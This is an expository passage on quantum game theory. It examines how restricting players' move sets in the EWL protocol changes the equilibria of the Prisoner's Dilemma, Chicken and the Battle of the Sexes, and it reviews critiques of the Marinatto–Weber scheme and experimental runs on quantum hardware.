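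The referee could also rename only Alice's moves. She then has C, D and X, while Bob has C, D and Q. Frackiewicz and Szopa find an equilibrium that pays 2.5 each, in which Alice mixes D and X equally and Bob mixes C and Q equally. Eisert and Wilkens found the same equilibrium for the full set of moves. The same classical game has now produced equilibrium payoffs of 3, 2.5 and 2.04, depending only on the names of the moves.

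The continuous two-parameter set also fails. Frackiewicz renamed Bob's moves and let the phase $\phi$ take any value, even above $\pi/2$. Alice can then answer any move of Bob's with one that gives her 5 and him 0. A pure equilibrium would therefore have to give these payoffs, but Bob always has a reply that gives him more than 0, so none exists.

The full set passes the test because adding a flip after every move in SU(2) gives SU(2) again. The four moves C, D, Q and X pass for the same reason. The test is thus a weaker form of closure. A set passes if adding a flip after any of its moves gives either a move in the set or a move with the same payoffs as one in the set.

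A game that fails the test can still be coherent. If the referee tells the players that leaving the qubit alone counts as cooperating, they know what they are playing. But that game is hard to call *the* quantum version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Frackiewicz and Szopa conclude that adding Q creates new games, which don't solve the original dilemma. Critics have made the same complaint about the EWL protocol as a whole, for other reasons.

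### A second two-parameter set

Flitney and Hollenberg had earlier shown how much depends on the choice of set. The 1999 set attaches the variable phase to the part of a move that leaves the qubit alone. They attached it to the part that flips the qubit instead, which in the notation used here gives

$$V(\theta,\phi)=\cos\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,C+\sin\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,(\cos\phi\,D+\sin\phi\,X).$$

This set contains C, D and X but not Q. Apart from the range of phases, the 1999 set becomes this one when both players rename their moves. Flitney and Hollenberg see no reason to prefer either set.

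In the second set, it is an equilibrium for both players to use the move halfway between D and X, $(D+X)/\sqrt2$. This holds at every level of entanglement, not only up to $\sin^2\gamma=\tfrac13$ as with the full set. Each player's payoff is $1+2\sin^2\gamma$, and a player who switches to C gets $2.5\sin^2\gamma$, which is always less. The three-move table above has no pure equilibrium because it omits this halfway move.

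The two sets lead to quite different payoffs:

| $\sin^2\gamma$ | First set (C, D, Q) | Second set (C, D, X) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 each | 1.2 each |
| 0.3 | 1.5 for one player, 3.5 for the other | 1.6 each |
| 0.5 | 3 each | 2 each |
| 1 | 3 each | 3 each |

The payoff rises smoothly in the second set, whereas the first has thresholds at $\tfrac15$ and $\tfrac25$. Both sets reach a payoff of 3 at maximal entanglement, but each does so by leaving out a counter-move, which is X in the first set and a combination of C and Q in the second.

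Flitney and Hollenberg also constructed a family of sets in which both parts of a move carry a phase. When the unflipped part has phase $\phi$, the flipped part has phase $k\phi$, where $k$ is a fixed number from 0 to 1. The 1999 set has $k=0$. The pair (Q,Q) is an equilibrium when

$$\sin^2\gamma\,\cos^2\tfrac{k\pi}{2}\ \ge\ \tfrac25 .$$

At $k=0$ the threshold is the familiar 2/5. It rises to 4/5 at $k=\tfrac12$, and once $k$ exceeds about 0.56, (Q,Q) isn't an equilibrium at any level of entanglement. One can therefore get a particular threshold above 2/5 by choosing $k$.

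The Battle of the Sexes shows the arbitrariness even more clearly. Two players want to choose the same activity, but each prefers a different one. The classical game has a pure equilibrium at each activity. At maximal entanglement, the first set removes the equilibrium that Alice prefers, and the second set removes the one that Bob prefers. Flitney and Hollenberg conclude that the new equilibria are artifacts of the chosen set and that, without a physical reason for the restriction, they reveal nothing significant about the underlying game.

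### Adding one move that passes the test

Frackiewicz and Szopa looked for restricted sets that don't depend on names. They started with C and D, gave both players the same third move, and required the resulting three-by-three game to stay the same, apart from the order of its rows and columns, when either player's classical moves change places. They assumed maximal entanglement. Their equations have 24 solutions, which produce only three different games. Apart from signs, the added moves are:

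| Added move | Effect |
|---|---|
| $(C+D)/\sqrt2$ | The same as tossing a fair coin between C and D |
| $(Q+X)/\sqrt2$ | A new game |
| $(C+D+Q+X)/2$ | All four outcomes are equally likely, whatever the opponent plays |

All three give equal weight to flipping and not flipping the qubit, so it doesn't matter which of the two is called cooperation. Q never flips the qubit and X always does, so neither can pass alone.

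Call the second of these moves $W=(Q+X)/\sqrt2$. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it gives:

| | Bob: C | Bob: D | Bob: W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: C | (3, 3) | (0, 5) | (3, 0.5) |
| Alice: D | (5, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.5, 4) |
| Alice: W | (0.5, 3) | (4, 1.5) | (2.25, 2.25) |

The best replies again form a cycle, from C to D to W and back to C. Frackiewicz and Szopa prove that the game has only one equilibrium, in which both players choose C with probability 1/4, D with probability 1/4 and W with probability 1/2. All four outcomes are then equally likely and each player averages 2.25, as in uniform play with the full set.

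This set also comes closer to being closed under composition. Flipping the qubit after W gives $(Q-X)/\sqrt2$, which is a different operation from W but has the same payoffs against C, D and W. The set is closed if moves with identical payoffs count as the same move.

The third move in the list makes the Prisoner's Dilemma even simpler. Its average payoff is 2.25 whatever the opponent plays, so it does better than D against a defector, and two players who both use it are in equilibrium.

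### Adding two moves

Frackiewicz, Gorczyca-Goraj and Szopa (2024), in *Permissible four-strategy quantum extensions of classical games*, extended the search to two added moves. In general, each added move must turn into the other when the player adds a flip, or into something with the same payoffs. They found five classes of solutions, labeled A to E, most of which contain an adjustable parameter. Applying their payoff formulas to the standard Prisoner's Dilemma gives these pure equilibria:

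| Class | Added moves | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| A | A phase change, and the same phase change followed by a flip | None for Q and X; 2.5 each when the phase change is half that of Q |
| B | Two versions of $(C+D+Q+X)/2$ | 2.25 each |
| C | Like B, but with unequal weights on flipping and not flipping | Between 2.25 and 2.5 each |
| D | Two combinations of C and D, or two of Q and X | Mutual defection for the first kind, none for the second |
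| E | A combination of D and Q, and one of C and X | Between 1 and 2.25 each if D outweighs Q, otherwise none |

Frackiewicz and colleagues work through an example from class C in which one added move, $U_1$, has weight 3/4 on leaving the qubit unflipped. If one player defects (D) and the other plays $U_1$, each gets 19/8 (2.375), and neither can do better by switching. The same game has a worse equilibrium, in which both players choose D with probability 1/3 and $U_1$ with probability 2/3. Each then averages 23/12 (about 1.92), less than in any equilibrium of the full game.

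All of these extensions except the purely classical ones have at least one equilibrium that improves on mutual defection. However, no pure equilibrium in any of the five classes gives both players more than 2.5. Making the added moves independent of names therefore prevents the players from getting the full payoff from cooperation.

Grzanka, Gorczyca-Goraj and colleagues (2025), in *QEGS*, describe a Mathematica package that automates the search. It takes any two-by-two payoff table and generates all the extensions by one or two moves that pass the test. It then marks the pure equilibria, the dominated moves and the moves with the best guaranteed payoff, and a slider shows how these change with the parameter. In one class A example, the package finds no pure equilibrium at a parameter value of 0.28 but two at 0.65. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, those two equilibria give 3.25 to a player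 who defects and 1.75 to one who uses the phase change.

The package can't yet find mixed equilibria, so it would report no equilibrium for the game with C, D and W. Grzanka and colleagues give an introductory example that shows why the test matters. They add a single move with weight 3/4 on Q and 1/4 on D. When both players use it, they are in equilibrium and each gets 43/16, about 2.69. This exceeds 2.5, but the move fails the test. Class E also adds the move's flipped counterpart, and the equilibrium disappears.

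### Evolutionary stability

Restricting the moves can also change which strategies survive in a population. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once everybody uses it, no sufficiently rare mutant strategy can spread. This requires every mutant either to do worse against a resident than another resident would, or to do equally well against a resident but worse against another mutant than a resident would.

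Iqbal and Abbott studied this in a coordination game, where both players receive $r$ if their recorded moves match and a smaller amount $t$ if they don't. Tossing a fair coin is an equilibrium of the classical game, but it isn't evolutionarily stable. Mutants who always play C do as well as coin-tossers against coin-tossers and better than them against other mutants, so they spread.

In the quantum game, Iqbal and Abbott replace the coin toss with the move $G=U(\pi/2,\pi/4)$. With the plus sign in $J$ that they use, the probability that a move $U(\theta,\phi)$ from the two-parameter set matches G is

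$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\sin\theta\,\sin\!\left(\phi+\tfrac{\pi}{4}\right)\sin\gamma .$$

Two players who both use G match with probability $\tfrac12(1+\sin\gamma)$. Any other move in the set matches G less often, so G is evolutionarily stable whenever there is some entanglement.

This no longer holds once players have the full set. The payoffs now depend only on whether the records match, and the inverse gate preserves that, so a phase change at the end of a player's move doesn't affect anyone's payoff. Every move therefore has a continuum of duplicates, which are different physical operations with identical payoffs. A mutant that uses a duplicate of G does as well as the residents in every encounter, so nothing stops it from drifting through the population. Iqbal and Abbott prove that no strategy in the full game, pure or mixed, is evolutionarily stable. G was stable in the two-parameter set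 only because that set happens to contain none of its duplicates.

If one merges all duplicates into a single strategy, G becomes stable again at any positive level of entanglement and resists every mutant group smaller than a fraction $\tfrac12\sin\gamma$ of the population. Iqbal and Abbott consider merging appropriate when the game's payoffs alone determine which strategies spread. It isn't appropriate if the duplicates differ in some other way that matters, such as the resources they require or their sensitivity to noise. Without merging, the whole family of duplicates is still stable as a group, since it resists every strategy outside it.

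The result for the two-parameter set also depends on the sign of $J$. With the corrected minus sign, the $\sin\gamma$ term changes sign, and two players who use G match less often than chance. At maximal entanglement they never match, and either would do better by switching to C, so G isn't an equilibrium. The move that replaces it has a phase of $-\pi/4$, which the two-parameter set excludes. The findings for the full set, with or without merging, hold for either sign with the appropriate move.

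Even with merging, the result covers few games. Both kinds of match must have the same payoff, and so must both kinds of mismatch, which excludes the Prisoner's Dilemma. Iqbal and Abbott show that the result can fail after a slight change in the payoffs, to $1$ and $1+\varepsilon$ for the two kinds of match and $\varepsilon$ and $0$ for the two kinds of mismatch. The classical equilibrium is still a fair coin toss. But at $\gamma=\pi/4$, a player with the full set can gain about $0.004\,\varepsilon$ by switching from G to one of its former duplicates, so G is no longer an equilibrium, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

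## What changes in Chicken and the Battle of the Sexes?

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one classical equilibrium, and both players would prefer another outcome. Chicken and the Battle of the Sexes have several equilibria, and each player prefers a different one. A quantum version of these games could help by adding an equilibrium that treats the players equally, or by leaving only one equilibrium.

### Chicken

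In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Flitney and Hollenberg use these payoffs:

| | Bob cooperates (C) | Bob defects (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates (C) | (3, 3) | (1, 4) |
| Alice defects (D) | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

In Chicken, each player does best to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects. The pure equilibria are therefore (C,D) and (D,C), and each player prefers the one in which they defect. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses either move with probability 1/2. Each player's expected payoff is then 2, and both defect a quarter of the time.

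At maximal entanglement, the EWL protocol extends the table as follows:

| | Bob: C | Bob: D | Bob: Q | Bob: X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: C | (3, 3) | (1, 4) | (0, 0) | (4, 1) |
| Alice: D | (4, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | (3, 3) |
| Alice: Q | (0, 0) | (4, 1) | (3, 3) | (1, 4) |
| Alice: X | (1, 4) | (3, 3) | (4, 1) | (0, 0) |

In the two-parameter set, which lacks X, the best reply to Q is Q. The classical equilibria disappear, because a player facing D gets 4 from Q and only 1 from C. For weaker entanglement, the probability formulas give Alice's payoff from $U(\theta,\phi)$ against Q:

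$$\Pi_A=\cos^2\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,(3-3\sin^2\gamma\cos^2\phi)+\sin^2\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,(4-3\sin^2\gamma).$$

In Chicken, a player whose opponent plays Q gets 3 by playing Q or $4-3\sin^2\gamma$ by defecting, so (Q,Q) is an equilibrium once $\sin^2\gamma\ge\tfrac13$. Below that level, one player uses Q and gets $1+3\sin^2\gamma$, while the other defects and gets $4-3\sin^2\gamma$. (Flitney and Hollenberg assign these two payoffs to the wrong players in their text.) As entanglement rises to the threshold, the Q player's payoff approaches 2 and the defector's approaches 3. At (Q,Q), both players get 3.

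If Bob tosses a fair coin between C and D in the maximally entangled game, each of Alice's four moves gives her an average payoff of 2, so the classical mixed equilibrium survives. Eisert and Wilkens, who double every payoff, therefore overstate the result when they call (Q,Q) the game's unique equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium survives at every level of entanglement, even with the full set of moves.

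Whether (Q,Q) is the only pure-strategy equilibrium depends on the sign of $J$. With the plus sign that Eisert and Wilkens used, Alice's payoff against $E=U(\pi/2,0)$, the quantum version of a coin toss, is $2-2\sin\theta\sin\phi$. She can't get more than 2, so (E,E) is a second pure equilibrium. With the corrected minus sign, her payoff is $2+2\sin\theta\sin\phi$. She can then do better than 2 by switching away from E, so (E,E) is not an equilibrium, and (Q,Q) is the only pure one.

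The set that Flitney and Hollenberg proposed, with X in place of Q, also has an equilibrium that gives each player 3 at maximal entanglement. Both players use $(D+X)/\sqrt2$ and each gets $3\sin^2\gamma$. The paper puts the threshold for this equilibrium at $\sin^2\gamma=\tfrac13$, but a player who switches to C gets $1+\tfrac32\sin^2\gamma$, so the correct threshold is $\tfrac23$.

### Chicken with all moves allowed

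With the full set, X earns 4 against Q, and the maximally entangled game has no pure equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium that Eisert and Wilkens found for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which Alice mixes C and Q equally and Bob mixes D and X equally, carries over. It again pays 2.5 each, the average of 1 and 4. If Bob replies to Alice's mixture with $w'C+x'X+y'D+z'Q$, he gets

$$\Pi_B=\tfrac32\,(w'^2+z'^2)+\tfrac52\,(x'^2+y'^2)\le\tfrac52 ,$$

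and the same formula with the coefficients exchanged holds for Alice.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this equilibrium exists only from $\sin^2\gamma=\tfrac23$ upward. In Chicken it exists at every level of entanglement, with payoffs of

$$1+\tfrac32\sin^2\gamma\ \text{ for Alice}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 4-\tfrac32\sin^2\gamma\ \text{ for Bob}.$$

Without entanglement, these are the payoffs of (C,D). More entanglement narrows the gap between the players' payoffs until both get 2.5. The same happens for (D,C), with the roles exchanged. Entanglement removes the conflict over who does better, but the players must still take different roles. If both mix C and Q, or both mix D and X, they average only 1.5.

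Eisert and Wilkens expected players to avoid that problem by playing uniformly at random, which gives each player a payoff of 2. They note that this is no more than each gets in the classical mixed equilibrium.

### A quantum player against a classical one

Ferraris and Umanità study Chicken, also called Hawk-Dove, with larger stakes. Two Hawks lose 25 each, two Doves get 15 each, and a Hawk facing a Dove gets 50 while the Dove gets 0. Alice is limited to classical strategies, while Bob may use all of SU(2). They prove that, whatever Alice's strategy, Bob has a quantum move that gives him a payoff at least as high as hers. He can get strictly more than she does unless she always plays Hawk and $\gamma\le\pi/4$.

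This is weaker than it sounds, because it compares Bob's payoff with Alice's, not with what he could have earned classically. A classical Bob who always plays Hawk also never gets less than Alice, and he gets more unless she always plays Hawk too. Bob therefore needs a quantum move to get more than Alice only when she always plays Hawk and $\gamma>\pi/4$.

The comparison also leaves out a gain for the quantum player. Against a Hawk, a classical player can get at most 0, by playing Dove. A quantum player can get $50\sin^2\gamma$ by using a flip that differs in phase from the classical one. At $\sin^2\gamma=0.3$, Bob gets 15 this way. Alice gets 35, so the paper's measure counts this as a failure, even though Bob gets 15 more than he could with classical play.

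Bob's move in the proof generally depends on Alice's strategy, which he wouldn't know in a simultaneous game. At maximal entanglement, however, Ferraris and Umanità give one move that works against every classical strategy, halfway between leaving the qubit alone and the phase-shifted flip. By their payoff formula, Bob averages $12.5+37.5\sin\theta$ with this move against a classical move with angle $\theta$, so he is guaranteed an average of at least 12.5. The most a classical player can guarantee is 0. Like the miracle move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob's move has this advantage only if his opponent can't use quantum moves.

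### The Battle of the Sexes

Alice wants to go to the opera (O) and Bob wants to watch television (T), but each would rather be together than apart. Flitney and Hollenberg use these payoffs:

| | Bob chooses opera (O) | Bob chooses television (T) |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses opera (O) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Alice chooses television (T) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |

Both (O,O) and (T,T) are equilibria. If each player insists on their own favorite, they spend the evening apart and get nothing. In the mixed equilibrium, each chooses their own favorite with probability 2/3. They miss each other five times out of nine, and each gets an average payoff of 2/3, which is less than either would get if both went to the other's favorite.

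Marinatto and Weber, in *A Quantum Approach To Static Games Of Complete Information* (2000), claimed that entanglement gives this game a unique solution. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The players receive two qubits in a joint state, such as $(|OO\rangle+|TT\rangle)/\sqrt2$.
2. Alice leaves her qubit alone with probability $p$ and otherwise flips it. Bob does the same with probability $q$.
3. A measurement of each qubit determines what the players do, and they receive the classical payoffs.

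There is no inverse gate. If the qubits start in $|OO\rangle$, the game is the classical one with mixed strategies, in which the players choose O with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Marinatto and Weber chose flipping a qubit and leaving it alone because these form the smallest set of operations that reproduces this game.

For the maximally entangled state, only two cases matter. If both players flip or neither does, the state doesn't change, and the measurement gives OO or TT with equal probability. Each player averages $(2+1)/2=1.5$. If only one flips, the state becomes $(|OT\rangle+|TO\rangle)/\sqrt2$, so they always miss each other and get 0. Each player's expected payoff is therefore

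$$\Pi_A=\Pi_B=\tfrac32\,\bigl[\,pq+(1-p)(1-q)\,\bigr].$$

There are three equilibria. In the first two, both players leave their qubits alone ($p=q=1$) or both flip them ($p=q=0$), and each player gets 1.5. In the third, both choose at random ($p=q=\tfrac12$), and each gets 0.75. Marinatto and Weber discard the third because its payoff is lower, and they count the first two as one solution because both produce the same final state.

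The equal weights in the starting state are essential. If OO had weight 0.8 and TT had 0.2, leaving both qubits alone would give Alice 1.8 and Bob 1.2, and flipping both would reverse the payoffs. The players would again prefer different equilibria.

*Compendium of Advances in Game Theory* (2025) still describes the entangled equilibrium as the game's only viable solution and says it rewards both players more than any other. The second claim is also wrong, because each player gets a higher payoff, 2, at their preferred classical equilibrium.

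### Benjamin's objection

Benjamin, in *Comment on: "A quantum approach to static games of complete information"* (2000), pointed out that the players still have a choice to make. Their payoffs now form this table:

| | Bob leaves alone | Bob flips |
|---|---|---|
| Alice leaves alone | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
| Alice flips | (0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |

Two equally good equilibria remain, and a player who doesn't know which one the other is aiming for can still end up with the worst result. Benjamin did grant that the scheme helps if the players may talk beforehand. They can immediately agree on either equilibrium because each player gets the same payoff from both, whereas in the classical game they would still argue about whose favorite to choose.

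Even that advantage depends on the allowed moves. It holds if the players may use any unitary operation, because OO and TT then remain equally likely and neither player can get more than 1.5. But a player who may also measure the qubit, and then choose whether to flip it, can set it to O or T, which restores both classical moves and the original conflict.

Marinatto and Weber answered in *Reply to "Comment on: A Quantum Approach to Static Games of Complete Information"* that rational players will not "refuse a certain gain" by flipping their qubits. Both equilibria produce the state the players already have, so flipping brings no benefit and risks a mismatch.

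The gain is certain only if the other player also does nothing, and whether they will is the point in dispute. Doing nothing earns 0 against someone who flips. The focal point proposed in the reply is plausible, since doing nothing stands out as the simpler choice, but it depends on how the referee prepares the qubits. If they had started in $(|OT\rangle+|TO\rangle)/\sqrt2$, exactly one player would need to flip, and two players who both did nothing would always fail to coordinate.

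Iqbal's thesis, *Studies in the Theory of Quantum Games*, reports that Nawaz and Toor later found a unique solution by starting from a more general state. To see how a different state might help, suppose the squared amplitudes are 3/8 for OO, 3/8 for TT and 1/4 for OT. Both pure equilibria now give each player 1.125, but if only one player flips, that player gets 0.25 and the other gets 0.5. Not flipping is now safer for both players, although they get less from coordinating than before.

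### A shared coin does the same

The entanglement in this scheme has no effect on the results. Suppose the players instead receive a matched pair of ordinary coins in closed boxes, both showing O or both showing T with equal probability. Alice leaves hers alone with probability $p$ and Bob leaves his with probability $q$. Then

$$P_{OO}=P_{TT}=\tfrac12\bigl[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\bigr],\qquad P_{OT}=P_{TO}=\tfrac12\bigl[p(1-q)+(1-p)q\bigr],$$

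which are the probabilities in the entangled game. It takes an operation such as the Hadamard, which makes amplitudes interfere, to tell an entangled pair from a matched one. Flips only exchange O and T, and the final measurement ignores phase.

A lottery over OO, OT, TO and TT with the matching probabilities can replace any starting state, including the three-part example above. Marinatto and Weber call the meaning of their result "in some sense obvious", since players who must act alike, sometimes choosing O and sometimes T, do best by dividing their evenings equally.

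In *Remark On Quantum Battle of The Sexes Game* (2001), Du, Li and colleagues also described the players' choices as classical mixtures of classical moves. They objected to calling the entangled state a strategy because preparing it takes a joint operation on both qubits, which neither player can perform alone.

Du and colleagues proposed letting each player draw at random from all of SU(2), still without an inverse gate. If both randomize suitably, each gets 0.75 whichever of these equilibrium strategies the other has chosen, so it doesn't matter if they choose different ones. They conclude that this removes the dilemma. But it has a large drawback, because the players now fail to coordinate half the time. The equilibria that give each player 1.5 also remain available, as Benjamin had shown, and the players still have the problem of choosing among them.

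### The same game in the EWL protocol

In another paper, Du and colleagues put the Battle of the Sexes through the EWL protocol with the two-parameter set. With O as leaving the qubit alone and T as flipping it, maximal entanglement gives:

| | Bob: O | Bob: T | Bob: Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: O | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Alice: T | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Alice: Q | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

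(O,O) is no longer an equilibrium, because Bob can switch to Q and change the outcome to TT. Alice cannot improve on (T,T) in the same way, because switching to O or Q would produce a mismatch. Du and colleagues found infinitely many equilibria, all with payoffs of 1 for Alice and 2 for Bob.

This bias comes from the allowed moves, although they attributed it to an asymmetry in the game itself. The classical game treats the players alike if one swaps the activities along with the players. Changing the allowed moves can therefore reverse the bias, as Flitney and Hollenberg's second set does. With X in place of Q, Alice can answer T with X and turn the record into OO.

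These results concern pure strategies. If both players choose between O and Q by tossing a fair coin, the table gives them 1.5 each on average, and neither gains by switching. This remains an equilibrium when the players may use every move, as does another in which both mix T and X. At weaker entanglement, the O and Q mixture gives Alice $2-\tfrac12\sin^2\gamma$ and Bob $1+\tfrac12\sin^2\gamma$, and the T and X mixture swaps these payoffs. As in Chicken, the players' payoffs in the two classical equilibria gradually even out as entanglement increases.

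The players also face the problem Benjamin raised. If one mixes O and Q while the other mixes T and X, they always fail to coordinate.

### The game, the scheme and the moves

The table compares the three games at maximal entanglement. The last row shows each game under Marinatto and Weber's scheme, starting from an equal superposition of CC and DD (OO and TT in the Battle of the Sexes).

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes |
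|---|---|---|---|
| Classical pure equilibria | (1, 1) | (1, 4), (4, 1) | (2, 1), (1, 2) |
| EWL with C, D and Q, pure | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (1, 2) |
| EWL with C, D and X, pure | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (2, 1) |
| EWL with all moves, two-move mixtures | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Marinatto–Weber, pure | (2.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

Whether a restricted set of moves can select a good outcome depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, mutual cooperation gives the players the highest equal payoff, and both two-parameter sets lead to it. In the Battle of the Sexes, no single outcome gives both players the same payoff unless they miss each other, so a pure equilibrium has to favor one of them. The allowed moves determine which player it favors, while in the other two games they determine whether full cooperation is an equilibrium.

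Whether players can still play the original game depends on the scheme. In the EWL protocol, players who only flip their qubits or leave them alone play the classical game, however strong the entanglement. In Marinatto and Weber's scheme with an entangled start, they do not, because no player can choose O or D for certain. This is how the Prisoner's Dilemma in the last row reaches a payoff of 2.5. If exactly one player flips, the outcome is CD or DC with equal probability, and switching would lower either player's average to 2. A pair of classical coins would produce the same payoffs.

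## What have experiments with quantum games shown?

In the experiments on quantum hardware described below, physicists choose the players' moves in advance, program them into the device, count how often it records each outcome and weight the counts by the payoff table. Khan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that independent players had never played a game on quantum hardware in real time, and they regard experiments like these as benchmarks for the hardware. People have played quantum games, but on ordinary computers that simulate the qubits.

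Running a quantum game on hardware can confirm that the device produces the outcome frequencies quantum theory predicts for given moves, but not that rational players would choose those moves or agree to the referee's rules.

### Nuclear spins at nineteen levels of entanglement

Du and colleagues published the first experiment in 2002. Their qubits were the spins of two hydrogen nuclei in molecules of the DNA base cytosine, held in a strong magnetic field at room temperature. Radio pulses carried out the players' moves by rotating the spins. The entangling gate used the natural 7.17-hertz coupling between the spins. The longer the experimenters let the coupling act, the larger γ became.

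For the inverse gate, the experimenters let the coupling continue until it had completed a full cycle. The waits for the two gates therefore added up to about 0.28 seconds for every value of γ, so the spins had about the same time to pick up noise. The spins keep their phases for roughly 3 seconds, which is long enough for both waits.

Du and colleagues tested 19 evenly spaced values of γ from 0 to π/2. They programmed the strategies as mutual defection at the six lowest values, D against Q at the next two, and (Q,Q) at the remaining eleven. The measured payoffs agreed with the theory to within a relative error of 8%. They attributed the error mainly to an uneven magnetic field, imperfect pulses and drift in the measurements.

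The resulting graph shows a payoff of about 1 at low entanglement and about 3 at high entanglement, but the payoff rises because the experimenters switched the moves from (D,D) to (Q,Q). In theory, (D,D) gives each player 1 and (Q,Q) gives each player 3 at every value of γ. Only the two settings in the middle range test how payoffs depend on entanglement. At γ = π/6, for example, the defector's theoretical payoff is 3.75 and the Q player's is 1.25.

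They also ran only the equilibrium moves. Testing an equilibrium directly requires running the alternatives too, such as D against Q at high entanglement.

Khan and colleagues note that it is uncertain whether the mixed states in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) experiments are entangled at all. An NMR sample contains an enormous number of molecules in a nearly random mixture of states. Experimenters prepare it so that a small surplus behaves like a pure state, then reconstruct that state from averages over the whole sample.

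### Four photons

Prevedel, Stefanov and colleagues (2007), in *Experimental realization of a quantum game on a one-way quantum computer*, used photons to avoid that ambiguity. A one-way quantum computer starts with several entangled particles and computes by measuring them. This one used four photons, with the qubits stored in their polarization. Measuring two of them, with an extra rotation where necessary, carried out the players' moves, and the other two gave the outcome.

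The four-photon state had a fidelity of 0.62 ± 0.01, where 1 is a perfect match with the intended state. A fidelity above 0.5 requires genuine entanglement of all four photons. The experimenters counted only the runs in which they detected all four.

Unlike Du and colleagues, they ran every combination of four moves (c, d, q(π/4) and q(π/2)), so they tested what happens when a player switches moves. They plotted the sixteen payoffs against the theoretical values and reported good agreement, but didn't give an overall error.

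The names of the moves are misleading, however, because the entangling gates in this experiment differ from $J$. Writing q for q(π/2), their formulas give these payoffs:

| | Bob: c | Bob: q | Bob: d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: c | (3, 3) | (0, 5) | (1, 1) |
| Alice: q | (5, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 5) |
| Alice: d | (1, 1) | (5, 0) | (3, 3) |

This is the table for C, D and Q in the EWL protocol, with q in the role of D and d in the role of Q. The equilibrium that gives each player 3 is therefore (d,d), as Prevedel and colleagues report. But they present c and d as the classical moves, and players who use only those two don't face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because they get 3 each if they match and 1 each if they don't. With the moves renamed, the experiment is a fair test of the restricted quantum game, in which q(π/4) is equivalent to a coin toss between cooperating and defecting. It doesn't include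 the counterpart of X, the move that would break the equilibrium.

Other optical experiments have been more accurate. Khan and colleagues describe one with payoff errors of 1 to 2 percent, which stored both qubits in a single photon, one in its path and one in its polarization. This makes the gates easier to implement, but the qubits can't be given to separate players. In another experiment, with a fidelity of 95%, the experimenters mixed data from different entangled pairs until no entanglement remained. The mixture still had discord, a weaker kind of quantum correlation, and the game could still show an advantage.

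### Ions and superconducting circuits

Trapped ions suit quantum games because they can store a qubit while a player decides and exchange information with photons. Khan and colleagues mention one experiment on a five-qubit ion computer that measured how the payoff changed with entanglement. The game was Bayesian, meaning players had private information, so it goes beyond the plain two-by-two case.

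Superconducting quantum computers are now the easiest to use because companies offer them online. *Nonclassical rules in quantum games* (2020) includes an EWL circuit run on ibmq_vigo, an IBM machine. When both players used quantum moves, the device returned the predicted outcome with probability close to one.

A much more detailed run comes from Díaz Agreda, Andrade Hoyos and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Implementation of the Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma on NISQ Hardware*. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player volunteers, and the volunteers share the cost. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the two-player game is a form of Chicken:

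| | Bob volunteers | Bob abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Alice volunteers | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 2) |
| Alice abstains | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

In the classical mixed equilibrium, each player volunteers with probability 2/3 and gets an average payoff of 1.33. If both play Q in the EWL game, both always volunteer and get 1.5, an improvement of 0.167. On IBM's ibm_kingston processor, the team measured an improvement of 0.16 to 0.17, with and without a correction for readout errors. They ran the circuit 40,960 times at each of four compiler settings.

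The average payoff is a weak test, though, because the two payoffs add up to 3 unless both players abstain. A device that wrongly recorded one volunteer instead of two would still give an average of 1.5. The classical equilibria in which one player volunteers and the other abstains have the same average, and the advantage of (Q,Q) over them is that it treats the players equally.

The problem gets worse with more players. Díaz Agreda and colleagues ran the game with up to nine players and found that the payoff stayed above the classical mixed equilibrium throughout, by 0.24 to 0.28 with nine. They conclude that the aggregate advantage is robust to noise. But pure noise would also beat the classical equilibrium. By their payoff formula, nine random bits would average about 1.89, compared with about 1.42 for the classical equilibrium, because it is very unlikely that all nine players abstain.

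Fidelity is the better measure here. It fell as the number of two-qubit gates grew from 4 to 32, but the probability of the intended outcome stayed above 70% after correction. As in the NMR run, all players used the predicted equilibrium move, so the experiment didn't test whether a player could do better by switching to another move.

The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Strategy Shows Payoff in Financial Games Played on Real Quantum Computer* describes two-player trading games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma, run on a quantum computer. In these games, advice from a quantum referee led to an equilibrium with higher payoffs.

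### When noise makes quantum players worse off

Errors can also enter before the game starts. In 2001, Johnson, in *Playing a quantum game with a corrupted source*, considered players who expect every qubit to arrive as $|0\rangle$, while a "demon" sometimes supplies $|1\rangle$ to everyone instead. His example has three players. With a clean source, the classical equilibrium pays 2 each and a quantum one pays 19/3 on average. If the demon interferes in a fraction $x$ of the rounds, these averages become

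$$\text{classical: } 2-2x,\qquad \text{quantum: } \tfrac{19}{3}-12x .$$

The quantum players do worse than the classical players once $x$ exceeds 13/30, or about 0.43. If the demon interferes every time, the quantum players lose an average of 17/3 each, while the classical players get 0. The quantum players' moves depend on the qubits arriving in the right state, and when they don't, a player can lose 9.

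According to Khan and colleagues, a later NMR experiment with three qubits varied the noise on the initial state in eleven steps, and the payoff fell as the noise rose. The measured frequencies differed from theory by 15 to 20 percent.

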